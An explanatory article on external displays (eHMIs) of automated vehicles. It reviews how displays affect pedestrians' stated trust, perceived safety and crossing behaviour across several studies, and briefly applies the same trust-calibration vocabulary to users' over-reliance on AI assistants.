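# When a display raises stated trust but not reliance: automated vehicles, AI assistants and the question of miscalibrated trust

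## Stated trust, reliance and what calibration means

An external display is a set of lights, symbols or text on the outside of an automated vehicle that shows other road users the vehicle's status or intention. Engineers also call it an external human-machine interface (eHMI). Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a driverless car with a lit band across its front slows down. She later tells a researcher that the band was reassuring. But the researcher also timed her, and she stepped out at the same moment as she had earlier, when the same car had no band.

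Researchers have looked for this pattern around automated vehicles, where the display is a light, and among users of AI assistants, where it is a citation or a disclaimer. The pattern's meaning depends on how one defines trust and what one thinks trust should match.

### What external displays show

Google filed the first known patent on external communication for autonomous vehicles in 2013. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) collected 620 publications on the subject from 2014 to mid-2025, 424 of them about pedestrians. Lights, such as bands and strips along the bodywork, are the most common design (163 publications), followed by screens (153). Fewer publications cover animated eyes and faces, sounds, crosswalks that the car projects onto the road, and mechanical arms or other moving parts (seven publications).

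Most of the messages concern automation status (the car is driving itself), detection (the car has registered the pedestrian) or the intention to yield. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (2019), a review of early experiments, describes a prototype that showed two of these on one strip of lights at the top of the windscreen. A light in the middle of the strip meant "I am in automated mode", and a light spreading to the full width meant "I am about to yield". Another prototype signalled detection with a light bar in the radiator grille, which came on when the car was 50 metres from the pedestrian.

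Of these messages, only the yielding signal directly helps a pedestrian decide whether to cross. A status light doesn't indicate whether the car will stop, so a pedestrian who crosses because of one has read something into it that its designers didn't intend. A detection light is more useful, but a car can detect a pedestrian and still have the right of way.

Some designs go further and instruct the pedestrian, with words such as "WALK". Most researchers now advise against this. According to *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization also recommends showing the vehicle's intention instead of commands such as "Go". The reason is that several people may be looking at the same sign, and crossing may be safe for only one of them.

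On public roads, regulators have mostly focused on the status message. Singapore already requires distinctive lighting on vehicles in automated mode. In October 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed rules for cyan lamps that would come on only when nobody on board has to watch the road. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that the draft specifies four to eight steady-burning lamps. Potter notes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without them would still be legal.

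Pedestrians can also learn a lot from a car with no display. Tran and colleagues describe movement cues, such as a car's speed, distance and braking, as pedestrians' main source of information in today's traffic. In trials where a hidden driver made an ordinary car look driverless, pedestrians mostly kept using these cues when they saw nobody at the wheel.

Braking is part of stopping, whereas a display light only signals that the car will stop. The light can therefore come on before the car slows, which gives pedestrians earlier notice, but it can also be wrong. Critics of external displays argue that a car's movement is already enough to settle most encounters, so displays are unnecessary. Supporters answer that a display can replace eye contact with a driver and help people who misread the car's movement.

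### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The standard source for the distinction between trust and reliance is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that draws on studies of trust between people as well as trust in machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that someone stands to lose something. Reliance is what the trusting person then does, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road because of what a car or its display indicates, or a user accepting an AI assistant's answer.

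The most widely cited of the other definitions at the time, from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Some authors went further and defined trust as the risky act itself. Lee and See reject both definitions because behaviour has causes other than trust, and I think that reason is hard to dispute. An operator's workload, self-confidence and grasp of the situation all affect whether they use a machine, so anyone who defines trust as use will count all those effects as trust.

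Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't. For example, operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". On this account, what people say and what they do can differ, and we don't have to assume that pedestrians are irrational to explain it.

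Researchers usually measure the attitude of trust by asking people to report it, typically on a rating scale. Trust reported this way is called stated trust. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey about fully self-driving vehicles, 75% of respondents reported more trust in the vehicle when it had a display, 5% about the same and 20% less. The survey also asked about perceived safety, meaning how safe people say they feel, and 80% felt safer with the display. Stated trust and perceived safety tend to rise and fall together, but a person can feel safe near a car they don't trust if it is far enough away. Neither percentage measures when respondents would have stepped off the kerb.

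### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Whether more trust is good or bad depends on the system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Lee and See plot this on a graph, with trust on the vertical axis and the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See call the region below it distrust, but undertrust is a clearer name because the person need not be suspicious of anything. Overtrust and undertrust are both forms of miscalibrated trust.

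A rise in trust is not an error in itself. Someone who trusts a vehicle much less than its reliability warrants becomes better calibrated as their trust rises towards the warranted level. To distinguish this from overtrust, a researcher needs to know how much the person trusted the vehicle at the start and how reliable it is. The comparison is difficult because a score of five on a seven-point trust scale does not correspond to any obvious level of reliability.

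Two other terms from the same paper, resolution and specificity, are useful for thinking about displays. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If a light band raised trust equally in cars that stop and cars that don't, average trust might be about right while resolution was very poor. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A pedestrian might have good grounds to trust a status lamp as a sign that the computer is driving, but much weaker grounds to trust that the computer has seen her.

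Miscalibrated trust is a fault in an attitude. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the matching faults in behaviour their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit.

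Overtrust may lead to misuse, and undertrust to disuse, but misuse and disuse are not part of what those terms mean. A person can overtrust a machine that they never have occasion to use, or rely on one they distrust because they are busy or have no alternative. The goal for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

The same vocabulary applies to AI assistants. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe over-reliance on language models as failing to correct their wrong recommendations. This definition concerns what users do with an answer, regardless of what they say about the assistant afterwards.

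### Four results of adding a signal

Once ratings and behaviour are separate measurements, adding a signal to a system can have four results.

| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings change** | The pedestrian reports more trust and steps out sooner | The pedestrian reports more trust and steps out at the same moment |
| **Ratings stay the same** | The pedestrian steps out sooner but reports no more trust | The signal has no measurable effect |

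The pedestrian in the opening example belongs in the top right cell, which we can call reassurance without behavioural change. Each experiment on vehicles and AI assistants in the following sections also fits in this grid, though its place is sometimes less obvious than it seems from the abstract.

A virtual-reality experiment at the German Aerospace Center shows how the sorting works and where it becomes difficult. In *Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles* (2021), 62 people stood at a simulated kerb and pressed a button when they intended to cross. They met ordinary cars, automated cars with a steady cyan band that showed only automation status, and automated cars whose band also showed that the car had detected them, that it intended to brake, or both. Every yielding car slowed in the same way, so the movement cues were constant. After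 each run, participants rated their certainty about the decision on a five-point scale.

| Vehicle | Mean decision time | Mean certainty (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, no display | 10.89 s | 4.07 |
| Automated car, steady status band | 10.85 s | 4.05 |
| Automated car, band with detection or intention | 10.26 s | 4.62 |

The steady band goes in the bottom right cell because neither measure changed. The more informative band goes in the top left because people decided about 0.6 seconds sooner and felt more certain.

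The informative band came on when the car was 26.3 metres away, and the braking began at 21.0 metres. At 30 km/h a car covers those 5.3 metres in about 0.64 seconds, which is almost exactly the time that people saved. They seem to have relied on the light in the ordinary sense, acting on it instead of waiting for the braking. This was reasonable, since the experimenters had told them that a car with this signal would definitely stop, and it always did. If the band had come on together with the brakes, it might have saved no time.

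The same experiment also recorded whether people turned their heads to check for traffic from the other side, and those checks did not differ significantly between the three kinds of vehicle. If head turns are the measure of reliance, the informative band moves to the top right cell, because certainty was higher but behaviour was unchanged. Either measure is defensible, since a person can rely on a signal by going sooner or by looking around less. Certainty about one's own decision is also not quite the same as trust in the vehicle. A display's place in the grid therefore depends on which rating and which behaviour are used.

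"Stays the same" normally means that a study found no statistically significant difference. Individual decision times here varied by more than a second around their averages, so an effect of a tenth of a second could easily have gone unnoticed. The grid also doesn't show whether a change is good. Stepping out sooner saves time if the car is going to stop, but it can be fatal if the car isn't.

The top right cell is the hard case, because it is unclear whether a signal that changes only the ratings shows miscalibrated trust. One could argue that a light that raises trust without making the car more reliable has pushed people towards overtrust, and that only luck has kept them from acting on it so far. One could also argue that they trusted the car too little before, or that trust that changes no decisions has not misled anyone. Choosing between these readings requires some account of how much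 trust the vehicle warrants and how much more trust would change a decision.

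## Two outdoor trials in which displays did not change crossing decisions

In two outdoor trials with real vehicles, displays had no significant effect on when people decided to cross. Neither trial clearly shows that displays raised trust either. Participants in the first gave high ratings of safety, but they felt just as safe without a display. In the second, nearly half of the participants said that a display makes the decision easier, but the reported opinions concern the usefulness of displays rather than trust.

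### An automated Jeep on a test track

*Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs in real world* (Horn, Madigan and colleagues, 2023) tested reactions to an automated Jeep Renegade in Orbassano, Italy. A computer controlled the Jeep's path and speed, and a safety driver sat ready for emergencies. Earlier test-track studies used a hidden human driver, who may brake a little differently from a machine.

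An LED band along the bottom of the windscreen could show two cyan patterns. In the full version, the whole band pulsed slowly to signal that the car intended to yield. In the partial version, a lit block 35 centimetres wide followed the pedestrian's movement to signal that the car had detected them. On other runs the band stayed dark. The researchers didn't explain either pattern to the participants, because they were testing how intuitive the designs were.

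Each participant stood beside the track and looked away from the Jeep, which approached at up to about 13 km/h. When the Jeep reached a cone 10, 15 or 20 metres away, the experimenter told the participant to step into the area covered by the car's sensors and turn to face the car. The car switched on its light, if it had one on that run, and braked. Participants raised an arm when they felt safe to cross, which ended the trial. Nobody walked in front of the car, so the raised arm is a proxy for stepping into the road.

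The researchers timed each decision from when the Jeep began to brake to when the participant's arm began to move. A negative time means the participant felt ready to cross before the braking started. Everyone did nine of these trials, one for each combination of light and distance. After each trial they rated, from 1 to 10, how confident they were in their decision and how safe they had felt. In fifteen further trials, participants raised an arm when they saw the light or when they noticed the car slowing. These always came after the crossing trials, so that questions about lights and braking wouldn't influence the crossing decisions.

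The abstract lists 20 participants, but 24 people took part. Two had no video recording, and the GPS signal dropped out during some of the other runs, so the measurements of behaviour cover fewer people than the questionnaires.

| Analysis | Participants |
|---|---|
| Crossing decisions | 20 at 10 m, 20 at 15 m, 17 at 20 m |
| Noticing the braking | 21 at 10 m, 19 at 15 m, 17 at 20 m |
| Seeing the light | 21 at 10 m, 19 at 15 m, 17 at 20 m |
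| Ratings of confidence and safety | 24 |
| Meaning and usability of the lights | 24 |

The counts in the first three rows come from the degrees of freedom the paper reports for each test, which here are one less than the number of people.

Neither light had a significant effect on crossing decisions at any distance. The p-values were 0.53 at 10 metres, 0.28 at 15 and 0.78 at 20. The usual threshold for significance is below 0.05. The paper plots the decision times but doesn't give average differences, so a reader can't tell how small an effect the trial could have detected. The lights also didn't significantly change how quickly people noticed the braking.

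Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. Participants could see both lights in daylight when they were looking for them, and they saw the partial band from further away than the full one in the 15-metre and 20-metre trials. But the trial didn't measure whether they noticed the lights while deciding whether to cross, which is harder than seeing a light when asked to look for it.

### Ratings near the top of the scale in every condition

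The abstract reports that participants received both displays well and gave high ratings of perceived safety and confidence. The average ratings don't support the conclusion that the displays made people feel better without changing what they did, though the abstract and the null result for crossing might suggest it at first.

| Rating (out of 10) | Distance | Full band | Partial band | No display |
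|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision | 10 m | 8.83 | 8.75 | 8.96 |
| | 15 m | 9.21 | 9.00 | 9.17 |
| | 20 m | 9.33 | 9.38 | 9.38 |
| Perceived safety | 10 m | 8.92 | 8.88 | 8.88 |
| | 15 m | 9.29 | 9.00 | 9.38 |
| | 20 m | 9.33 | 9.33 | 9.21 |

People felt safe and confident around this car with or without a light on. The largest advantage of a display over no display was 0.12 of a point, for perceived safety at 20 metres. At 15 metres, people felt slightly safer with no display than with either light. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Horn and colleagues say in the body of the paper that the displays had no effect on how safe or confident people felt. The trial therefore belongs in the bottom right cell of the grid, where neither ratings nor behaviour change.

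The lights may have reassured some participants without this showing in their ratings. The scale stopped at 10, and the averages without a display were already between 8.88 and 9.38. Even if every participant had answered 10 whenever a light was on, the average could have risen by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. This is called a ceiling effect, because someone who already answers 10 can't report feeling safer, even if they do.

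With no display, average confidence rose from 8.96 when the Jeep was 10 metres away to 9.38 when it was 20 metres away. The researchers didn't test differences between distances, but the increase suggests that the scale may have had room for a shift of about 0.4 points. If a light had reassured people as much as ten extra metres of road, its effect might have been visible at 10 metres, where ratings were lowest, but no such rise appears there.

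The setting probably caused the ceiling. The Jeep moved at about the speed of a relaxed cyclist, it braked for the participant, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The participants all worked for Centro Ricerche Fiat, the carmaker's research centre, although none had expertise in automated driving. The researchers chose employees because of ethical and security concerns about putting people near an automated vehicle. Employees may be more willing than strangers to believe that a company prototype will stop. A display can only reassure people who feel at least a little unsafe at the start, and this trial had very few of them. Light bands did raise ratings in other trials with different vehicles and people.

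The claim that participants received the displays well is also weaker than it sounds. It rests partly on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which about 68 is average. The full band scored 68.05 and the partial band 66.17. The paper describes participants as "rather indecisive" when discussing these scores, but concludes that they rated both designs highly. In any case, the scores can't be compared with the condition without a light, where there was no display to rate.

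*Designing interaction of automated vehicles for mixed traffic environment* (Tango, 2020), an earlier presentation on the trial by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that the partial band led to better ratings of the car's speed and stopping behaviour than no display did. It also suggests that this design may increase confidence and comfort. If that result held, some ratings would have risen while crossing decisions stayed the same, and the partial band might belong in the top right cell. But the presentation gives no figures, and the 2023 paper doesn't report the result. Rating how well a car brakes is also not quite the same as rating one's own safety. The paper's table of averages is stronger evidence, and there the partial band did no better than a dark windscreen on confidence and safety, apart from 0.12 of a point at 20 metres.

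### What participants thought the lights meant

After the 24 trials, Horn and colleagues asked participants how they had interpreted each light. Participants could give more than one answer, and two independent raters sorted the answers into categories.

| Interpretation | Full band (29 answers) | Partial band (24 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The car detected me | 13 | 6 |
| The car detected me and my position | 0 | 8 |
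| The car is braking | 5 | 3 |
| It is safe to cross | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| No interpretation | 4 | 5 |

Participants understood the partial band roughly as its designers intended, since 14 of the 24 answers mention detection. The designers wanted the full band to convey an intention to yield, but only nine of the 29 answers concern braking or safety to cross, while 13 describe detection. Many participants therefore still had to watch whether the car slowed down.

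This may help to explain why people decided sooner in the German Aerospace Center's virtual-reality experiment, where they knew what the signal meant. People in Orbassano had to guess its meaning. The two experiments also differed in speed, setting and the way people responded, so the earlier decisions can't be attributed to the instructions alone. The question about meaning came at the end, after trials devoted to looking for the lights, so the answers may not match what people thought while deciding whether to cross.

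Horn and colleagues emphasize speed and distance most. They cite earlier work in which flashing headlights sped up crossing only at about 40 to 56 km/h and with gaps of two to three seconds between vehicles, and suggest that an effect might also appear if the Jeep drove faster. They also note that people felt slightly safer when the car was further away, whatever its display.

Their explanation is plausible given the speeds and distance involved. At 13 km/h, a car that doesn't brake takes about 5.5 seconds to cover 20 metres, long enough for someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second to cover almost eight metres, or about two traffic lanes. When the Jeep was 20 metres away, a participant could often have crossed safely even if it had never slowed, and so had little use for a signal that it would yield. The participants seem to have recognised this, because at that distance most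 of them raised an arm before the Jeep began braking.

The explanation works less well at 10 metres, where an unbraked Jeep would have arrived in under three seconds. That is barely enough time to cross one lane, so whether the car would stop mattered much more. The lights still made no significant difference. Perhaps people could see the braking clearly, or perhaps they didn't know that the light was related to stopping. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the Jeep always approached at the same low speed and nobody learned what the lights meant. Tango describes the Jeep as a demonstrator for parking lots, and the null result is best read as a finding about unexplained lights at parking-lot speeds.

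### A van disguised as driverless

The earlier trial has the opposite weakness, because its participants said a lot about the display but the reported questions weren't about trust. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, at Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Lab, studied 50 people who had to decide when to cross in front of a van. Clamann writes in *Making driverless cars safe for people on foot*, an article for The Conversation, that the team disguised the van to look driverless.

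A large screen on the front of the van showed either advice (a "walk" or "don't walk" signal) or information (the van's current speed). Nextgov's *Will Pedestrians Be Able to Tell What a Driverless Car Is About* (2016) quotes Clamann explaining that a falling number would mean the van was slowing and that zero would be the safest reading. The same article gives the number of displays as 35, which is hard to reconcile with the two types that it and Clamann describe.

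Neither type of display significantly changed how long people took to decide, compared with no display. In *Did It See Me?*, a presentation of the results, Clamann (2017) reports that 38 of the 50 participants (76%) said they saw the display and six (12%) said they used it to make their decision. About a quarter did not notice the display and so could not have acted on it. But inattention explains only a small part of the result, because most of those who noticed the display said they had not used it either.

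When the researchers asked for the main information behind the decision, 56% named the vehicle's distance, 46% its speed, 24% the density of traffic and 4% the display. The total exceeds 100%, so some people must have named more than one. The answers agree with the decision times, but they are self-reports, and a person can respond to a light without realising it. The 12% is therefore evidence of what people believed had influenced them, and the evidence about their behaviour comes from the decision times.

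Clamann's explanation is that people have crossed roads for years by judging speed and distance, and they kept doing so out of habit when the vehicle had a screen. The explanation for the Jeep is different, because there speed and distance may have been enough for people to decide. The Duke results fit both explanations. If habit is the cause, a display might begin to change decisions once people have learned to use it, but practice would make little difference if speed and distance already give people enough information.

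The results also fit a third explanation, that the screens were hard to use. Clamann calculates that letters must be six inches tall to be legible from 100 feet (about 30 metres), so a screen displaying "safe to cross" has to be 47 inches wide. Nextgov reports that a screen legible from 200 feet would have to be more than 100 inches wide, wider than most cars. A pedestrian who judges a gap while the vehicle is still far away may have decided before any text is readable. A message on one van also gives no information about other traffic, which a quarter of participants named as a main consideration.

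The trial's best candidate for a gap between feeling and action is Clamann's report that 46% of participants said a display makes the crossing decision easier, almost four times the share who said they had used it. Participants also thought that automated vehicles need additional displays. But someone can consistently say that displays are helpful and that they didn't need this one. Finding a display helpful is also not the same as trusting the vehicle or feeling safe near it, and neither Clamann's presentation nor the article in The Conversation reports a rating of trust or perceived safety. The reported results place the van in the right-hand column of the grid, where behaviour stays the same, but choosing its row would require such ratings from people who met it with a display and without one.

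## Light bands that raised felt safety, including on vehicles that did not yield

Neither outdoor trial showed a display raising trust or perceived safety. Other experiments measured ratings and crossing behaviour with and without a display. In most of them the display raised at least one rating, but its effect on behaviour is harder to establish, partly because the claims in some abstracts are stronger than the results support.

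### A yielding signal on vehicles that kept driving

In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022), 149 people watched twelve short videos online that were filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint. An automated vehicle, either a small car or a city bus, approached at 30 km/h through a shared space, where no signs indicate who goes first. It braked in half of the videos and kept its speed in the other half. The vehicle had no light, a steady light band that showed only that it was automated, or a band that began to pulse 25 metres from the pedestrian. Participants had learned from tutorial videos that pulsing meant the vehicle intended to yield.

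In two of the twelve videos, called failure trials, the band pulsed to signal that the vehicle was yielding, but the vehicle never slowed. Every video stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their willingness to cross in front of it, how much they would trust it to stop, and whether its behaviour had enhanced their safety.

| Vehicle did not yield | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
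|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to cross, car | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to cross, bus | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |
| Perceived safety, car | 2.37 | 3.17 | 3.58 |
| Perceived safety, bus | 2.37 | 2.97 | 3.73 |

For vehicles that did not yield, perceived safety rose, and so did willingness to cross, by 1.66 points for the car and 1.88 for the bus. The abstract mentions only the rise in perceived safety, so a reader might think people were reassured without changing their behaviour. People were almost as willing to cross in front of a car that kept driving with a pulsing light (3.55) as in front of a braking car with no light (3.96).

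The light raised willingness by about the same amount whether or not the vehicle slowed, as the analysis found no interaction between light and braking. Trust followed the same pattern, averaging 2.74 with no light and 4.38 with a pulsing one. Braking changed the light's effect only on perceived safety, where the reported averages imply that the pulsing light added about 1.9 points when the vehicle yielded and 1.3 when it didn't.

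The average safety ratings for the non-yielding car were higher with the pulsing light, although they are described as lower in one sentence of the results, evidently by mistake. For the car, the pulsing light's advantage over a steady one (p = 0.023) does not meet the study's stricter threshold of 0.003 for such comparisons. The rise compared with no light is clear for both vehicles.

In the failure trials, people who were more willing to cross also tended to say that the light had helped them decide. The correlation was 0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is overtrust that affected intended behaviour, because a false signal made people more willing to step out.

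How dangerous that would be on a street is less certain. A vehicle at 30 km/h covers 11 metres in 1.3 seconds, so anyone who stepped out would have depended on it braking at once. But an average of 3.5 is slightly below the middle of the scale, and nobody had to step out. The vehicle could also still have stopped within those 11 metres by slowing at about 3.2 m/s², less sharply than in the final braking in the videos where it did yield. Someone who believed the light could have expected it to brake late, and the video ended before they could see whether it did.

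### What a steady light did

In the 2021 virtual-reality experiment *Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles*, a steady light band had almost no effect on how pleasant, calm and in control people felt, as rated on nine-point scales. It also left their decision times and certainty unchanged. These results offer little sign that the band reassured people without changing their behaviour, which was plausible because a steady status light doesn't signal yielding.

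| Rating (out of 9) | Ordinary car | Steady band | Band with detection or intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 7.46 | 7.51 | 8.14 |
| Calm | 7.33 | 7.27 | 7.83 |
| Control | 7.08 | 7.11 | 7.82 |

Only the informative band differed significantly from the ordinary car. Perceived safety cannot be compared in the same way, because the experimenters asked whether the displayed information had made people feel safer and reported the answers only for the informative designs. A steady light might have raised perceived safety without anyone recording it, but it did not change certainty, pleasantness, calm or control.

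The online videos gave a slightly different result. Averaged over all vehicles, the steady light significantly raised trust, from 2.74 to 2.97. Willingness to cross rose from 2.82 to 3.12, but the 2022 video study does not report that difference as significant. This difference in significance is poor evidence that the light changed trust but not intention, because willingness rose by more points than trust did.

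### A van with a hidden driver

In *From Visions to Reality*, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) moved from videos to an enclosed test track in Braunschweig, where 43 people crossed in front of a Mercedes van with blacked-out windows. A hidden driver controlled the van, a setup called a Wizard-of-Oz study, and all but one participant believed it was driving itself. Unlike the Jeep trial, the experiment recorded actual crossing, because participants walked the whole way across.

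The van approached at 30 km/h with no light, a steady cyan band or a band that began to pulse at 27.5 metres. It started to brake either at that point or later, at 20 metres. The researchers tracked the van and the pedestrian with a laser scanner and used the data to calculate crossing initiation time, which is how long a pedestrian waits before starting to cross. The starting point for this measure varies between studies, and here it was the moment the van began to brake.

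| Measure | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing initiation time | 2.50 s | 2.66 s | 1.52 s |
| Trust in the vehicle's behaviour (out of 7) | 5.07 | 4.74 | 5.53 |
| Perceived safety while crossing (out of 7) | 5.21 | 4.99 | 6.01 |
| Perceived safety of the vehicle's behaviour (out of 7) | 4.88 | 4.42 | 5.73 |

The trust figure for no light is the average of the early-braking and late-braking runs.

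With the pulsing light, people started about a second sooner and gave higher ratings on both measures of safety. According to the abstract, they also found it more trustworthy than no light, but that difference was not significant. Trust was significantly higher only when compared with the steady light.

The 2021 experiment left open whether people gained time only because the light came on before the braking. The Braunschweig results help answer that. On the late-braking runs, the pulse also began before the braking, by a similar margin, and seven people set off before the van had slowed. On the early-braking runs, the pulse and the braking began together, but people still set off 1.1 seconds sooner than without a light, so a pulsing band seems easier to notice than gentle braking.

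Participants could reasonably rely on this light. The researchers had explained the patterns and asked them to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield. The van sometimes drove past without stopping, but never with its light on, even during practice. The experiment therefore tested how people use a signal they understand and have no reason to doubt.

The steady light had little effect on when people started to cross, but it unexpectedly lowered their rating of the vehicle's behaviour from 4.88 to 4.42, a shift towards worry. The other two ratings in the table did not fall significantly. Lau and colleagues suggest that participants were waiting for a pulse that never came. That explanation depends on their having seen the pulsing design, so the result may not apply on roads where automated vehicles only ever show a steady light.

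### Two abstracts that go beyond the measurements

In Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, 18 people crossed a virtual street. According to the abstract, external communication increased both perceived safety and trust. In the part of the experiment that compared vehicles with and without a display, trust rose from 3.08 to 3.89 out of 5, but perceived safety showed no significant effect. Perceived safety rose with repetition in a later part, between the second and third encounters with a stream of non-yielding vehicles, but every vehicle there had the display, so the rise can't count as an effect of adding one.

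From start to finish, people took 17.89 seconds with the display and 20.62 without it, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.046). When Colley and colleagues analysed time at the kerb and time on the road separately, neither changed significantly. People decide whether to cross while at the kerb, so the display had no clear effect on the measurement nearest to that decision. With 18 participants and many statistical tests, chance could account for either result.

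The display gave people a reason to wait as well as to go, because the first automated vehicle signalled that it would not yield and a later one signalled that it would. On some runs three simulated pedestrians walked out anyway, which cut the average wait at the kerb from 14.62 to 9.23 seconds.

In the same experiment, a countdown on the bonnet of a stationary vehicle showed how long the vehicle would stay stopped. The countdown did not significantly change trust, perceived safety or crossing times, but participants reported less mental effort with it.

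In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) studied a harder crossing, with one lane of virtual traffic in each direction. A vehicle in the near lane always yielded, but traffic in the far lane might not. The 32 participants met vehicles with no displays, unlinked displays and linked displays. An unlinked vehicle projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped, regardless of traffic in the far lane. A linked vehicle projected a red crossing until the far lane was also safe, then turned it green.

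| Measure | No display | Unlinked displays | Linked displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing initiation time | 12.76 s | 10.50 s | 12.17 s |
| Perceived safety, change on a 5-point scale | – | +0.32 | +0.39 |
| Trust, change on a 5-point scale | – | +0.52 | +0.38 (not significant) |
| Collisions in 96 crossing trials | 7 | 10 | 12 |

With unlinked displays, people reported feeling safer and trusting the vehicles more, and they started crossing 2.26 seconds sooner, measured from when the vehicle in the near lane began to slow. In interviews after collisions, three participants said they had taken the green crossing as a sign that the whole road was safe, when it applied only to the near lane. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of specificity, because the participants trusted the signal for a part of the road it did not cover.

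Linked displays seem more like a case of reassurance alone. Perceived safety rose, but crossing initiation time, trust and collisions did not differ significantly from those with no display. The abstract's claim that linked displays "encouraged cautious crossings" rests on interviews, in which people described the red crossing as a reminder to stay alert. The timings do not establish extra caution, and linked displays had the most collisions, though the differences between conditions could easily be due to chance.

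The unchanged average is also hard to interpret because the linked display did not always show the same message. In one of the three traffic scenarios, the crossing stayed red throughout. People also responded differently to the red crossing. Among the 16 participants who had received no explanation of linked displays, six described hesitation or reluctance to cross, and seven said they had carried on as usual because the vehicle had stopped. If a display delays some crossings and speeds up others, the average can stay the same even though individuals behave differently. Tran and colleagues therefore show that ratings rose while average behaviour did not change, but they do not show that people ignored the display.

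### Ratings that rose while crossing times did not fall

*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study at a Spanish university in which a computer-driven car approached a real crosswalk at 30 km/h while one of 32 participants walked up to the crossing. A strip of lights on the bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green as it began to brake. The car braked gently from 40 metres on some runs and abruptly from 20 metres on others. Participants had first seen a run in which the car did not stop, so that they would not assume it would yield.

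After each run, people rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would yield. The main behavioural measure was how far away the car was when they stepped into its lane; a greater distance meant an earlier crossing. The averages below are calculated from the published counts of answers.

| Braking | Confidence, no display | Confidence, display | Effect on distance at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
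| Gentle | 5.25 | 6.16 | Stepped out with the car further away |
| Abrupt | 4.69 | 5.31 | No significant increase |

The display significantly raised confidence with both gentle and abrupt braking, but people crossed earlier only when the braking was gentle. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people perceived in the car's movement outweighed the information from the lights. The timing of the lights may also have contributed. On the abrupt runs the strip stayed red until the car was 20 metres away, so it gave nobody a reason to cross before the braking began. The Braunschweig van's light saved time even when it came on with the brakes, but participants there had been told to go as soon as they recognised that the van would yield.

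The paper also measured time to collision, the seconds the car would have needed to reach a pedestrian at its current speed. With abrupt braking and a display, people stepped out with significantly less time to collision. The paper doesn't give the size of the difference or mention it in the discussion. People may have gone slightly later, or the display may have made them accept a tighter margin, which would be a worrying change in behaviour. They did not cross earlier, but it would be too strong to say that they behaved the same.

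Lau and colleagues describe a 2020 field study by Faas and colleagues that seems to fit the pattern. People crossed in front of a real vehicle at an intersection without signals, and the vehicle had either no light band or one of several versions. People felt safer and reported more trust when the vehicle had a display, but the times at which they started crossing did not differ significantly. On average, they set off earliest with a band that showed the vehicle's intention and latest with no band, so there may have been a real change in behaviour that the study could not confirm.

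The most convincing null result comes from *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026), which compared two displays. In a virtual shared space, 40 people encountered automated vehicles approaching from both sides at 20 km/h. The vehicles had no display, a light band that pulsed when they braked, an augmented-reality display, or both. The augmented-reality display showed each vehicle's planned path on the road and marked where it would stop, as if the pedestrian were wearing smart glasses.

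| Both vehicles yielded | Crossing initiation time | Perceived safety (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 13.92 s | 4.40 |
| Light band | 12.69 s | 5.25 |
| Augmented reality | 11.46 s | 6.05 |
| Both displays | 11.48 s | 6.48 |

On its own, the light band changed both ratings and behaviour, reducing crossing initiation time by 1.23 seconds. When added to augmented reality, it raised perceived safety by a further 0.43 points (p = 0.018) but changed crossing initiation time by only 0.02 seconds. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.1 seconds for that difference, so an effect as large as 1.23 seconds would have been obvious.

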